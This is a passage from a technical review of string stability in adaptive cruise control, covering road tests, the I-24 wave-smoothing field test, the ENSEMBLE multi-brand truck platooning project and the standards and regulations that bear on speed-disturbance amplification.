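Ford's main claim was that ACC did better than human drivers, which does not require string stability. If each human driver enlarges a drop in speed by 30 percent and each ACC car enlarges it by 10 percent, ACC improves traffic but is still string unstable. Gunter and colleagues accept that this may be true of the systems they tested, but left the comparison with human drivers to later work.

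Other comparisons with human drivers were less favourable to ACC. In the reanalysis of the Hungarian and Swedish recordings, 87.5 percent of the estimated gains for manual driving were below one. On the hilly course, Ciuffo and colleagues compared the followers' energy demand at the wheels with the leader's.

| Leader's speed | Extra energy, human drivers | Extra energy, longest ACC gap | Extra energy, shortest ACC gap |
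|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 13.6% | 9.6% | 28.9% |
| 50 km/h | 16.7% | 21.9% | 29.2% |
| 60 km/h | 10.8% | 2.4% | 24.0% |

ACC was clearly worse than the human drivers at the shortest gap, but better at two of the three speeds at the longest gap. However, the team helped the human drivers by telling them to drive normally and close any widening gaps, and by radioing warnings of danger ahead.

Ordinary drivers can be much less steady. Korbmacher and colleagues cite a Japanese experiment in which 22 people driving around a ring produced a traffic jam without any obstacle. So whether ACC improves on human driving depends on how attentive the drivers are and on the car's gap setting. People can also look several cars ahead, which most ACC systems cannot do.

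### A newer car that never settles

The most recent of these road tests took place in Germany in November 2023. Donà, Mattas and colleagues, in *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication*, describe about 3,000 kilometres of driving with three cars that had state-of-the-art driver assistance. One could not hold a constant speed behind a car that did. Its speed swung about 0.9 metres per second above and below the average, with a period of 27 seconds. The team recorded 40 stretches of this and found no link between the size of the swing and the speed of travel.

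This car is not stable on its own, as the theory of string stability usually assumes each car to be. It creates a disturbance that the cars behind it have to absorb, and the disturbance's period makes that harder. By the gain formula, the Arizona saloon at its shortest setting would enlarge a 27-second swing by more than a fifth, and so would each identical car behind it.

Donà and colleagues removed the oscillation from the car's recorded speed and recalculated its fuel consumption, which fell by only about 1 percent. They then simulated mixed lines of ACC cars behind a lead car whose speed oscillated in the same way.

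| Effect of adding the oscillation | Line of 5 cars | Line of 20 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Average strength of acceleration and braking | +50% | +111% |
| Ratio of the last car's speed drop to the leader's | +3% | +19% |
| Traffic flow | −0.03% | −1.5% |

These simulations may exaggerate the effect, because real systems probably ignore very small changes in the speed of the car ahead. But on the road, the car directly behind the oscillating one did not damp the oscillation. A test that measured only the oscillating car's response to a braking leader might have missed the fault. The researchers found it because the driver noticed it on the speedometer, and they then added long stretches at constant speed to their plans.

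These tests provide little evidence that newer systems do better. In a 2025 review, Korbmacher and colleagues still concluded that the ACC systems on sale were not string stable. But the tests of commercial cars in their review were published in 2021 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about cars built from 2024 to 2026. Makers can change a controller's weights without changing its hardware, so a result for one model year may not hold for the next.

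### Cars built to damp waves

A separate group of experiments tested whether cars designed to smooth traffic could do so. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) describes runs with 21 or 22 cars on a ring, one of which had a wave-damping controller. In the first run, humans drove all the cars at first, and a wave appeared after 79 seconds. At 126 seconds the team switched on the controller with a target speed of 6.5 metres per second, and the swings in speed shrank. They shrank further as the team raised the target to 7 and then 7.5 metres per second.

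On a ring, each disturbance eventually returns to the controlled car, which can damp it again. On a motorway, the wave moves back through the traffic without returning, and drivers can change lanes around the controlled car, so the next test used far more cars.

From 14 to 18 November 2022, a group of universities put about 100 specially equipped cars into ordinary traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency* identifies them as Nissan Rogues. The cars ran several control algorithms, according to *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test*. Roadside cameras tracked the surrounding vehicles too, so the researchers could see how other traffic responded.

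Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, analysed the effect of a single controlled car in one of the four lanes. They found smaller swings in speed over time and smaller differences in speed between vehicles. This is direct evidence from dense traffic that one car can damp a wave without cooperation from the drivers around it. However, the team could not observe the same morning's traffic without the controlled car for comparison.

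Two later second-hand accounts describe broader benefits but give no figures for their size. Korbmacher and colleagues report that a controller trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a program for good results, improved traffic flow and reduced stop-and-go waves. *Teaching Cars to Drive* (2025) says the organisers reported lower energy consumption for all drivers.

*Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) instead estimates how far emissions could fall if traffic flowed more smoothly. Its researchers generated more than 500,000 vehicle trajectories from recordings of weekday morning traffic on the same road over nine weeks in 2024. The recordings are full of stop-and-go waves and provide a realistic baseline for the estimate, but the study did not put controlled cars on the road to smooth the traffic.

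## Trials that joined vehicles from different makers by radio

ERTICO, a European association for intelligent transport, reported that trucks from seven European makers drove near Barcelona as a single platoon on 23 September 2021. Each maker had built its own controller, but all the trucks used the same radio protocol. Most of the faults the makers listed after joint testing concerned coordination, such as which position a truck held or which encryption key it used. Only some of the faults could also make a disturbance grow. The trucks kept time gaps close to those of ordinary adaptive cruise control (ACC), so the trial was not a demanding test of what radio adds to string stability.

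### Earlier trials

European truck makers had already linked trucks by radio, for example in the European Truck Platooning Challenge of 2016. But each had developed its own communication system, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Platooning becomes a reality in Europe* (2022), so trucks of different makes had no common way to exchange data.

The Grand Cooperative Driving Challenge, a competition held at Helmond in the Netherlands in 2011 and 2016, put independently written controllers in the same line of vehicles. Teams brought their own vehicles and control software, while the organisers set the rules and the messages that the vehicles exchanged. The 2011 contest tested platoon following. In 2016 the teams also had to merge two platoons into one lane and cross a junction cooperatively, which required vehicles to exchange requests and replies as well as continuously send their speeds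 and accelerations.

*Truck platooning projects, programs and cooperation groups* (Schmeitz, 2022) describes Sweden4Platooning, a project from 2017 to 2019 in which Scania and Volvo trucks used a shared system to platoon over 12,000 kilometres of normal goods transport between Malmö and Jönköping. Sweden4Platooning passed its radio protocol on to the seven-brand project ENSEMBLE.

### One imaginary truck and seven brands

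The Dutch research organisation TNO led ENSEMBLE, which ran from June 2018 to March 2022 with 20 million euros of EU money. The partners specified an imaginary "white-label" truck with only the features that all makers had in common. *Final Version Functional specification for white-label truck* (Mascalchi, Willemsen and colleagues, 2022) divides the truck's software into layers. The tactical layer handles joining, leaving and data sharing, and has to work identically in every brand. The operational layer includes the controller that sets the truck's speed and following distance. Each maker wrote its own version of the operational layer, subject to shared requirements.

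| Subject | Requirement on every truck |
|---|---|
| Target time gap | The driver selects it, between 1.4 and 1.6 s |
| Smallest time gap | Never below 0.8 s, even briefly |
| Disturbances | Keep the selected gap without amplifying changes of speed |
| Ordinary braking | No harder than needed to keep the gap, and at most 3.5 m/s² without a completed collision warning |
| Opening a gap | At most 10 km/h slower than the lead truck, slowing by at most 0.5 m/s² |

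String stability was therefore a formal requirement, but it included no limit on the gain at particular frequencies and no test manoeuvre. ENSEMBLE's braking function uses the acceleration that the truck ahead broadcasts, so a truck's gain depends on both its own driveline and that of the truck ahead. Differences between drivelines cancel along the line only if all trucks use the same feedback rule and time gap and the radio link is perfect, and ENSEMBLE left the feedback rule to each maker. A maker that tested only its own trucks could not be sure they would meet the requirement when following another maker's truck.

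Each truck broadcasts both its actual and its requested acceleration. The makers agreed that the requested deceleration should be the value the truck sends to its own brakes, which removes one of the ambiguities that can make a following truck react too strongly or too weakly.

*Platooning protocol definition and communication strategy* (Atanassow, Sjöberg and colleagues, 2022) specifies the messages that trucks use to form and run a platoon. To announce that others can join it, a truck adds a field to the position message that connected vehicles already broadcast. Trucks inside the platoon exchange encrypted messages and send the control message every 50 milliseconds. The protocol also defines new data fields for a truck's total weight, its power-to-mass ratio and the slope of the road.

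Trucks need such data because a heavily loaded one may fall behind on a hill. It can send the truck ahead a request to limit its speed or acceleration, and that truck can pass the request forward, adjusted for its own limits. The lead truck can then drive at a pace that the weakest truck can match. However, makers could decide how their trucks responded, or let the driver switch the response off.

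The rule on opening gaps prevents a different problem, in which speed reductions add up along the line. If seven trucks travelling at 80 km/h lengthen the time gaps between them by one second each, the last truck has to fall back about 133 metres relative to the leader. If every truck drove 10 km/h slower than the one directly ahead, the last would slow to 20 km/h. ENSEMBLE instead limits each truck to 10 km/h below the lead truck's speed, so the last truck stays at 70 km/h and the manoeuvre takes about 48 seconds.

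### Why the gap grew to 1.5 seconds

ENSEMBLE first planned platoons of up to seven trucks with a time gap of at least 0.8 seconds at 80 km/h (de Jongh and van de Sluis, 2019, *Operational (non-automotive grade) ITS-G5 communication, supporting the multi-brand truck*). A preliminary safety analysis then put this design in the car industry's most demanding safety class, because the driver remained responsible at such a short distance. Meeting that class's requirements would have defeated the aim of a first system that makers could introduce soon.

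A simple calculation shows how much the distance between trucks matters. At 80 km/h, a truck that brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops in 41 metres, while a follower limited to 3.5 metres per second squared needs 71 metres. If both brake at the same instant, the follower hits the truck ahead at a time gap of 0.8 seconds (18 metres) but stops about 4 metres short at 1.5 seconds (33 metres). A braking delay of 0.2 seconds uses up those 4 metres, so early warning by radio is valuable even at the longer gap. Makers could add harder automatic braking after a collision warning, but ENSEMBLE did not require it.

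The partners defined two functions. In the support function, which they built, a driver in every truck steers and remains responsible, and the time gap between trucks is about 1.5 seconds. In the autonomous function, only the first truck needs a driver who is responsible for driving, and the gap could shrink to 0.3 seconds. The partners specified the autonomous function but did not build any of it, because some of the automated driving technology it depends on was not ready.

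### Eight smaller tests before all brands met

The makers began with simulation. Schmeitz, Yalcinkaya and van den Brand (2019), in *Generic open-source RCP-level reference implementation of the Tactical Layer*, ran the common software on two simulated trucks that could exchange platoon messages only through real radio units. This gave each maker a benchmark for its own version of the software. De Jongh and van de Sluis built a tool that let a maker test its radio unit against a virtual truck without waiting for another maker to visit.

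The versions were not all independent. *EU ENSEMBLE Project* (Schmeitz, Willemsen and Ellwanger, 2023) reports that Daimler built the common reference software directly into its truck. This let the team keep improving the software during the project.

After testing their own trucks, the makers met in small groups. Mascalchi and colleagues list the sessions:

| Date | Place | Makers and suppliers |
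|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | AstaZero, Sweden | MAN, Scania, Volvo Group |
| September 2020 | Helmond, Netherlands | DAF, Daimler, ZF/Wabco |
| March 2021 | Aldenhoven, Germany | DAF, Iveco, MAN (communication only) |
| June 2021 | AstaZero, Sweden | Scania, Volvo Group |
| June 2021 | Papenburg, Germany | DAF, Daimler, Iveco, MAN |
| July 2021 | Helmond, Netherlands | DAF, Daimler |
| August 2021 | AstaZero, Sweden | Scania, Volvo Group |
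| August 2021 | Jeversen, Germany | Daimler, Iveco |
| September 2021 | IDIADA, Spain | All, for the first time |

Volvo Group makes both Volvo and Renault trucks, so the seven brands belonged to six participants, which form 15 possible pairs. Only nine of those pairs had attended a session together before the one in Spain. Neither Scania nor Volvo Group had attended one with DAF, Daimler or Iveco. MAN was the only participant that had attended sessions with both groups. It had tested with Scania and Volvo Group in March 2020, and Atanassow and colleagues revised the protocol several times after that.

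Pandemic travel restrictions forced the partners to cancel a planned rehearsal with all brands, so they had to spend extra time at the final event making their versions compatible.

### Two readings of one rule

In Spain, the makers discovered that they had interpreted part of the protocol differently. When the platoon changes, a message with a new encryption key passes backwards from truck to truck and prompts each one to update its position in the platoon and the total number of trucks. Some implementations broadcast the new numbers as soon as the message arrived, while still using the old key. Others waited until they had switched to the new key, which happens only after the message has reached the last truck.

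For a short time, trucks in the same platoon could broadcast conflicting position numbers and totals. This did not threaten string stability in the support function, because its gap control depends on the truck directly ahead, not on position numbers. But it could disrupt functions that depend on knowing which truck is first or last. The makers agreed on a temporary fix for the demonstration and left the permanent rule to later standardisation.

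The same mismatch could be more serious with other controllers. In the scheme of Qiu and colleagues, a follower's control settings depend on its position in the line. A follower that had its position wrong could apply the wrong settings, which would affect how disturbances grow.

### Old data, lost messages and duplicate requests

In their review of the tests, Mascalchi and colleagues describe other weaknesses. They say the lost and duplicate messages described below can happen, but they do not report that either occurred in Spain.

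One weakness is that a message can contain measurements of different ages under a single timestamp, because most data from the truck's internal network refresh much faster than the position from its satellite receiver. ENSEMBLE required positions accurate to 1 metre, but a truck at 80 km/h covers 2.2 metres in a tenth of a second. The receiver in TNO's reference radio unit updated only once a second, in which time the truck covers 22 metres. De Jongh and van de Sluis therefore considered that receiver suitable for keeping time but not for precise positioning.

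Outdated position data mainly endangers a truck's check that the vehicle ahead is its platoon partner, since the truck can measure the gap itself by radar. Outdated acceleration data would threaten string stability because it acts like a delay in the radio link. Mascalchi and colleagues suggest giving each group of signals that refresh at similar rates its own timestamp.

Lost messages also affect the two kinds of data differently. Trucks send a control message every 50 milliseconds, and a receiver raises an alarm after 150 milliseconds without one, so two messages in a row can be lost without triggering it. The newest acceleration value may therefore be up to 150 milliseconds old. By the earlier calculations for cars, a time gap of 1.5 seconds can tolerate a delay of more than 200 milliseconds.

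When a truck sends a request only once, no later message replaces it if it is lost. For example, a truck might never receive the announcement from the truck ahead that the platoon is to split between them. That is a failure of coordination rather than string instability. Mascalchi and colleagues propose repeating such a request over several messages. Three repetitions would fit the timeout well, because either at least one copy arrives or the gap in messages lasts long enough to trigger the alarm.

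But sending the same message twice can cause a fault of its own. Suppose a truck asks to join from behind and its request reaches the truck ahead over two channels:

1. The truck ahead answers the first copy by creating a platoon with key 1, and sends that key to the joining truck.
2. It then processes the second copy as a new request and creates key 2, which it never sends.
3. The joining truck encrypts its messages with key 1, and the truck ahead can still read them.
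4. The truck ahead starts to encrypt its own messages with key 2, and the joining truck cannot read them.

The link then works only from back to front, so the follower no longer receives early notice of braking from the vehicle ahead and has to rely on its own sensors. This can threaten string stability if the maker chose weights that work well only with radio data. The receiver can avoid the problem by using the time or sequence number already in each message to recognise and discard copies.

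### The cost of checking every message

Security checks can slow the messages down. Each truck signs its control messages so that others can verify the sender, and this takes much more computing than encryption. In a stress test with two makers' communication systems, a platoon size of eight trucks affected the exchange of messages at 20 per second.

A truck that checks every message from the others in its platoon has to verify 40 a second in a platoon of three and 140 a second, or one every 7 milliseconds, in a platoon of eight. If the hardware can't keep up, messages arrive late or not at all, and the problem gets worse as the platoon gets longer. Of the weaknesses listed, this one is the most directly relevant to string stability, because a controller that passes a test in a platoon of three may fail in a platoon of eight, where its data are older.

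Mascalchi and colleagues suggest that encryption alone is probably sufficient, or that trucks could sign messages less often. They also identify an attack that makes this choice harder, in which a vehicle repeatedly joins the platoon and leaves at once, each time keeping keys that let it read all messages for up to a minute. If trucks stopped signing their messages, a vehicle with the shared key might also be able to forge them and so cause a truck to follow too closely.

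Connected vehicles are supposed to change their digital identity as they drive so that nobody can track them. ENSEMBLE also did not implement this privacy measure, which trucks would need in ordinary traffic, so the tests could not show whether a follower would still recognise its partner after an identity change.

### What the trucks showed about string stability

The published summaries of ENSEMBLE claim better damping but give no measurements comparing the last truck's speed swings with the first's. Connected Automated Driving describes the support function as able to damp braking waves, and Hoedemaeker, in *Overview of the project*, lists better damping among the benefits of adding radio to ACC. The partners concluded that the function was technically feasible, which is a broader and weaker finding than string stability.

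The test plan did include the necessary measurements. Ladino, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2022), in *Impact on Traffic Flow*, recommended recording each truck's speed, acceleration and gap every tenth of a second, partly to measure how these varied in a mixed-brand platoon. Such records can be used to calculate the gain from one truck to the next. *ENabling SafE Multi-Brand pLatooning for Europe*, a page on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research results, lists separate reports on the track and road tests.

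Even a smooth run at 1.5 seconds would not prove that the radio link was responsible. In theory, a controller without radio can be string stable at that gap if the truck responds within 0.75 seconds. Many production controllers fall short of this, and the cars tested by Gunter and colleagues were unstable even at gaps of 1.7 to 2 seconds. Seven trucks that damped a disturbance at 1.5 seconds would have done better than those cars, but the reason could be careful tuning rather than the radio link. To separate the two effects, the makers would have to repeat the manoeuvre with the radios switched off. They would also have to compare the mixed line with a line of each brand to find the effect of mixing brands.

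The results do not apply to a gap of 0.3 seconds. With the car settings used earlier, a follower at that gap can tolerate a delay of only about 0.025 seconds. If messages are sent every 0.05 seconds, the newest value is already 0.025 seconds old on average, even if the radio adds no delay. A controller for such short gaps would need better tuning, more frequent messages or data from vehicles further ahead.

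Differences in braking would matter more too. At 80 km/h, a gap of 0.3 seconds is less than 7 metres. If the truck ahead brakes at 6 metres per second squared and the follower can manage only 5, the follower needs 8 metres more to stop and hits it. In Hoedemaeker's outline of the autonomous function, each truck would estimate its braking ability from the state of its brakes and tyres, its load and the road surface, and the gap would vary between 0.3 and 1.2 seconds as a result.

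### Why platooning did not follow commercially

When ENSEMBLE ended in 2022, the support function, which makers could introduce, offered haulage companies no direct return. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, this function keeps trucks 1.5 seconds apart, no closer than many already drive, so it saves no fuel, and every truck still needs a driver. The project's economic analysis found a direct business case only for the autonomous function, mainly because it would make better use of drivers' time. That function would require changes to European laws on following distances, driver alertness, and driving and rest times.

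Trucks do save fuel at shorter distances. Schmeitz reports a German trial in which two MAN trucks covered about 35,000 kilometres at 15 to 21 metres apart, or roughly 0.7 to 0.9 seconds at 80 km/h. They used 3 to 4 percent less fuel, and the driver of the second truck had to intervene only once every 2,000 kilometres. But both trucks came from one maker, so the trial did not involve the problems of a shared protocol.

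The support function would mostly benefit other road users, and the benefit depends on the traffic. Ladino and colleagues simulated platoons of up to seven trucks on a motorway where cars merge from a slip road.

| Average delay per vehicle | No platoons | Platoons at 1.5 s | Platoons at 1.0 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks are 10% of traffic | 37 s | 46 s | 51 s |
| Trucks are 30% of traffic | 102 s | 85 s | 97 s |

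In the simulation, platoons reduced delays only where trucks were common. Elsewhere they made it harder for cars to merge at speed, and the shorter gap between trucks made this worse. The close spacing that saves fuel can therefore delay other drivers near junctions. Because the simulation used one model for all platooning trucks, it cannot show whether differences between brands would change the result.

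Most other trials have not mixed makes. Schmeitz describes an American test planned with four identical trucks at time gaps of 0.6 to 1.8 seconds. In 2022, TNO drove two trucks with the same platooning system between Venlo and the port of Rotterdam, according to its *Final evaluation report on vehicle data* (2023). A Canadian project for forest roads, begun in 2021, aimed to have a driverless following system by 2026 that would work with trucks from any maker, but it planned to test the system on trucks from only one maker.

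## What standards and vehicle rules require

Vehicle standards in 2026 specify in detail what connected vehicles send one another, and regulations require makers to show that each automated vehicle is safe. Few of these rules address how a disturbance changes as it passes from car to car. The closest are a European legal requirement that fully automated vehicles show "stable, low-dynamic, longitudinal behaviour" and a clause in a new UN regulation on unreasonable disruption of traffic. Neither limits how much a disturbance can grow from one car to the next, which is why the Joint Research Centre has argued since 2021 for an explicit string-stability requirement.

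### Four kinds of requirement

A message-format rule fixes which fields a message contains and how a computer encodes them. SAE International's *Performance Requirements for Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC) and Platooning SET File* (2023) sets only the format, in a file that a program can compile so that any two makers' software can write and read the same data.

A rule on message meaning and timing specifies what a value stands for, how old it may be and when it takes effect. The truck makers in ENSEMBLE agreed, for example, that the requested deceleration is the value a truck sends to its own brakes.

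A single-vehicle rule limits how each car behaves, whatever information it receives. For cars without radio, the rule can require a speed gain of at most one at every frequency, meaning that a car's speed swings are never larger than those of the car ahead. A line of cars that meet this limit won't amplify speed swings, even if the cars come from different makers, and each maker can check its own cars.

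In joint testing, vehicles from different makers drive together before they go on sale. These tests matter more when vehicles communicate by radio, because a car's gain then depends on the car ahead as well as on its own settings. They also show where two makers have interpreted the same sentence in a standard differently.

### Standards for cruise control and for messages

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers adaptive cruise control (ACC) in ISO 15622. The current edition is *Intelligent transport systems* (2018). ISO's abstract for the planned successor lists control strategy, minimum functions, the driver interface, diagnostics, reaction to failure and performance tests. These rules apply to individual vehicles, and the list does not include string stability.

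ISO 15622 bears on the problem indirectly. Its minimum functions include following by a time gap, according to a summary of the standard. This steers makers away from the fixed-distance rule, although a time gap alone does not guarantee string stability.

ISO 20035 (*Intelligent transport systems*, 2019) sets performance requirements and test procedures for cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) systems that a driver supervises. It does not cover coordinated platoons with very short gaps. ISO 4272 covers the functions and operation of truck platooning systems.

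Segata and colleagues wrote in 2021 that work on J2945/6, a CACC standard from the US engineering association SAE International, had been stuck since 2015. They also wrote that standards bodies had not yet recommended performance masks (limits within which a system's response has to stay) for CACC.

After a delay, SAE International published the first release of *Performance Requirements for Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC) and Platooning* on 26 October 2023. The release defines both functions but sets requirements only for CACC, leaving those for platooning to a later release. It covers message elements and restricts CACC to controlling speed and distance, with a time gap, under the driver's supervision. The scope statement does not mention string stability.

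The time-gap restriction also removes one source of incompatibility. A PATH controller, which keeps a fixed distance and follows the platoon's leader, does not count as CACC under this definition. However, two cars that meet the definition may still use different weights and react differently to the same message.

European message standards deliberately don't specify how a vehicle should react to a message. Atanassow and colleagues describe two messages that the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has standardised. Vehicles broadcast the cooperative awareness message all the time, which gives data such as their type, speed, position and heading. They send the hazard warning only while a danger, such as a stationary vehicle, lasts. An industry group has worked out which conditions should trigger a warning, so the standards come with some rules on what a message means as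 well as on its format.

Each maker decides what its cars do with a message, and Atanassow and colleagues expected brands to compete on how they use the data they receive. The first services only alert the driver, so such differences do little harm. In automatic following, however, the size and timing of the response determine whether a disturbance grows, and the message standards do not cover either.

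The awareness message also describes what a vehicle is doing, but a controller like Ploeg's needs the acceleration that the vehicle ahead has just commanded. ENSEMBLE had to add this value to its own messages. To get the same benefit across brands, a car maker would need a common field for the commanded acceleration, with an agreed meaning.

### Rules for assisted and automated driving

In Europe and many other countries, a maker needs official approval before it can sell a type of vehicle, and UN regulations set common conditions for that approval. Ciuffo and colleagues examined the first UN regulation on automated vehicles, Regulation 157, as adopted in 2020. At that time it covered cars that keep their lane on motorways at up to 60 km/h without the driver's intervention. It included safety tests and a minimum time gap for each speed, but no requirement or test for string stability.

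Ciuffo and colleagues saw no guarantee that the new vehicles would be string stable, because the minimum gaps were similar to those they had measured on cars in Hungary. The theory supports their conclusion, since a minimum gap does not restrict the controller's weights.

UN Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance, in which the car steers and keeps its distance but the driver remains responsible. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DCAS* (2024), an entry in a database of vehicle rules, the regulation requires the car to monitor whether the driver is paying attention, escalate its warnings if the driver is not, and eventually stop safely.

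The Joint Research Centre tried to add string stability to this regulation. It submitted a proposal dated 12 March 2024 to a UN working session on 15 March, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A related document is titled *String-stability requirements for DCAS vehicles*. Neither document's database entry records an outcome.

Even if regulators accepted the proposal, it would leave out many of the cars that researchers have tested, because the regulation applies to systems that control both steering and speed, not to ACC alone. In the EU, its technical requirements are voluntary for vehicles with such a system, according to a 2026 amendment on EUR-Lex. The European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) reports that in January a UN working party endorsed rules that permit previously restricted features in these systems.

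The EU has separate approval rules for fully automated vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers automated parking and vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on a predefined route. Its clause on stable behaviour requires the vehicle to anticipate what other road users will do, including those that cut in. "Stable" could mean individual stability, string stability or a smooth ride, and each would need a different test.

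Other parts of the regulation would not reveal amplification either. For example, it limits horizontal acceleration to 2.4 metres per second squared in vehicles with standing or unrestrained passengers. In the earlier worked example, a speed swing of 1 metre per second grew to about 3 metres per second in the tenth follower. With a period of 21 seconds, that follower's acceleration would peak at about 0.9 metres per second squared, well below the limit.

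The vehicle must also record events such as collisions and the start of emergency braking. If a disturbance grows along a line of cars until the last one has to brake hard, that car records an emergency, but the cars that amplified the disturbance may record nothing. The regulation defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable conditions. A car that amplifies disturbances less than a human driver does could meet that standard and still be string unstable.

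The Commission left a common data format for multi-brand platooning out of the regulation because standardisation was still under way. European approval rules for these vehicles therefore did not specify what data trucks of different makes should send each other. They also set no limit on how much a following truck may amplify a disturbance.

The UN's vehicle standards forum has since approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) dates the vote to 24 June.

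Draft Regulation 185 is still awaiting adoption. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries of the draft on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It therefore cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027. A companion document, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, extends the approach to countries with other certification systems.

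The new rules rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on a maker's safety management, its safety case (a documented argument that its vehicle is safe) and monitoring of vehicles in use. The co-chair of the responsible working group explained this to the forum, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*.

A maker could include its car's gain in that argument. But if one authority accepts a gain of 1.05 and another requires 1.00, no one can predict how a mixed line will behave. A gain of 1.05 also looks harmless to an assessor who considers only one car.

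The clause on unreasonable disruption of traffic could cover amplification, depending on how authorities interpret it. In April 2026 the UK proposed guidance to clarify that ordinary interactions, such as joining from a slip road, slowing for traffic lights and waiting to turn, do not break the rule even if others have to adjust their speed (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). That is sensible for a single encounter, but it could also excuse a car that brakes slightly harder than the one ahead, because this too only makes the next car adjust its speed. To cover string stability, the guidance would need to state how much extra braking is unreasonable.

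| Document | Status in December 2026 | What bears on string stability |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 15622, ACC | 2018 edition current; draft of a new edition with ISO's members | Following by a time gap |
| ISO 20035, CACC | Confirmed in April 2025 after a review | Performance requirements and tests |
| SAE J2945/6, CACC | First release published in October 2023 | Following by a time gap; message elements |
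| ETSI messages | Published standards | Data for the follower; response left to makers |
| UN Regulation 157, lane keeping | In force | Minimum time gaps |
| UN Regulation 171, assisted driving | In force | Proposal for a requirement, March 2024 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, automated driving | In force, changed in March 2026 | "Stable, low-dynamic, longitudinal behaviour" |
| UN Regulation 185, automated driving | Open to objections until the end of January 2027 | Clause on unreasonable disruption of traffic |

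### Which rule would have caught which failure

Most of the amplification that researchers have measured on roads and tracks occurred between cars that exchanged no messages, so better message standards would not have affected it.

| Measured failure | Kind of rule that would have caught it | What the rule would need to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Seven identical cars turned a 6 mph drop in speed into 25 mph | Single vehicle | A gain limit that covers slow speed swings |
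| Hills set off growing disturbances among ten cars in Hungary | Single vehicle | A limit on how far a slope may change the car's speed, as well as a gain limit |
| A newer car's speed kept swinging behind a steady leader | Single vehicle | A long test at constant speed |
| Early European platooning trucks could not exchange data across makes | Message format | Common fields and encoding |
| Trucks in ENSEMBLE interpreted the rule on new position numbers differently | Meaning and timing | The moment at which a new number takes effect |
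| A radio-linked car amplified more behind a less similar car | Joint testing | Runs behind lead cars with different delays |

ENSEMBLE's string-stability requirement had no numerical limit or test manoeuvre, so each maker could judge compliance in its own way. To be useful in a line of vehicles from different makers, a rule on behaviour has to specify what to measure, what disturbance to apply and what result counts as a pass.

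Joint testing would also have caught the fault in the seven identical cars, but it requires far more tests. If 15 makers sell ten models each, a gain limit requires tests of 150 models, while testing every model behind every other requires 22,350 pairings at a single gap setting. For radio-linked cars, it would be more practical to use a few reference vehicles that represent slow and fast drivelines. A report from the Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre, offers a high-level framework for testing and evaluating platoons that use CACC, but the framework does not oblige makers to test with one another.

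### The case for a mandatory requirement

Ciuffo and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre argue that string instability is not inherent in ACC. The cars they tested often damped disturbances when following at long gaps on the flat track, so stability depends on how makers design and set the controller. Regulators could therefore require string stability and let makers decide how to achieve it, by lengthening the minimum gap, responding faster or tracking several vehicles ahead.

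The problem becomes more urgent as more drivers use ACC, because long lines of cars using it become more common. If cars mix at random and 20 percent use ACC, the chance that six particular cars in a row all use it is about 1 in 16,000. At 60 percent, the chance is about 1 in 21.

Instability mainly harms the people in the cars behind. On the flat Hungarian track at 40 km/h, five followers with short gaps needed on average 32 to 37 percent more energy at the wheels than the leader. With long gaps, the increase was at most 8.5 percent. The driver of the first amplifying car hardly notices the effect, so buyers give makers little reason to fix it, which is a good argument for a rule.

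Radio could also solve the problem, but Ciuffo and colleagues considered it too uncertain to wait for, partly because most countries had not settled how vehicles may use it to cooperate. They also worried that automated vehicles would repeat the history of ACC, which was introduced amid high hopes for traffic flow but with few requirements. By 2021, a UN working group had accepted that automated vehicles should not disrupt the normal flow of traffic. Ciuffo and colleagues wanted to turn that principle into an explicit string-stability requirement. The disruption clause in the new regulation keeps the principle but omits the measurable limit they wanted.

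### Objections and what a test could settle

A string-stability rule might lead makers to lengthen gaps, which would reduce road capacity. If each car takes up 8 metres of road in addition to its time gap, a lane moving at 30 metres per second carries about 2,040 vehicles an hour with gaps of 1.5 seconds and about 1,390 with gaps of 2.32 seconds.

This comparison overstates the loss if short gaps make traffic unstable. In Hungary, the short-gap line lost most of its advantage after a single drop in speed. Makers can also comply without longer gaps, because a car that responds faster can be string stable at a shorter gap. The loss from a rule therefore depends largely on how quickly production cars can respond and how much smoothness their makers will give up.

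Other drivers are also more likely to cut in when gaps are longer, and each cut-in causes a larger disturbance. Suppose a 5-metre car enters the middle of a gap at 30 metres per second, matching the speed of the traffic. In the standard model, with a typical production weight of k₁ = 0.05, a follower with a 1.5-second target is then 25 metres too close and brakes at about 1.2 metres per second squared. A follower with a 2.32-second target is 37 metres too close and brakes at about 1.9. A rule that rewards faster responses instead of longer gaps would avoid much of this, and a test that includes a cut-in would show whether a maker had found a gentler way to reopen the gap.

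Hills are a harder problem for the proposal. Ciuffo and colleagues concede that a string-stability requirement is difficult to verify in all driving conditions. In their tests, amplification was always stronger on the hilly course than on the flat one. They attribute the initial disturbances to the delay before a car's engine or brakes respond to a change in slope, which a gain test on a flat track would miss. Regulators could add a test in which the car follows a steady leader over a known slope, but even if every car passes, gap errors can still accumulate when a hill disturbs each car in turn. Flat-track certification would therefore exclude the worst cars but would not ensure smooth traffic everywhere.

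The gain test need not take long. If the lead vehicle varies its speed through five cycles at each of four periods, 10, 20, 40 and 80 seconds, one run lasts 12.5 minutes. Testing three gap settings at each of three speeds would take nine runs, or just under two hours. A run at 30 metres per second covers 22.5 kilometres, so the test needs a large oval or a quiet motorway.

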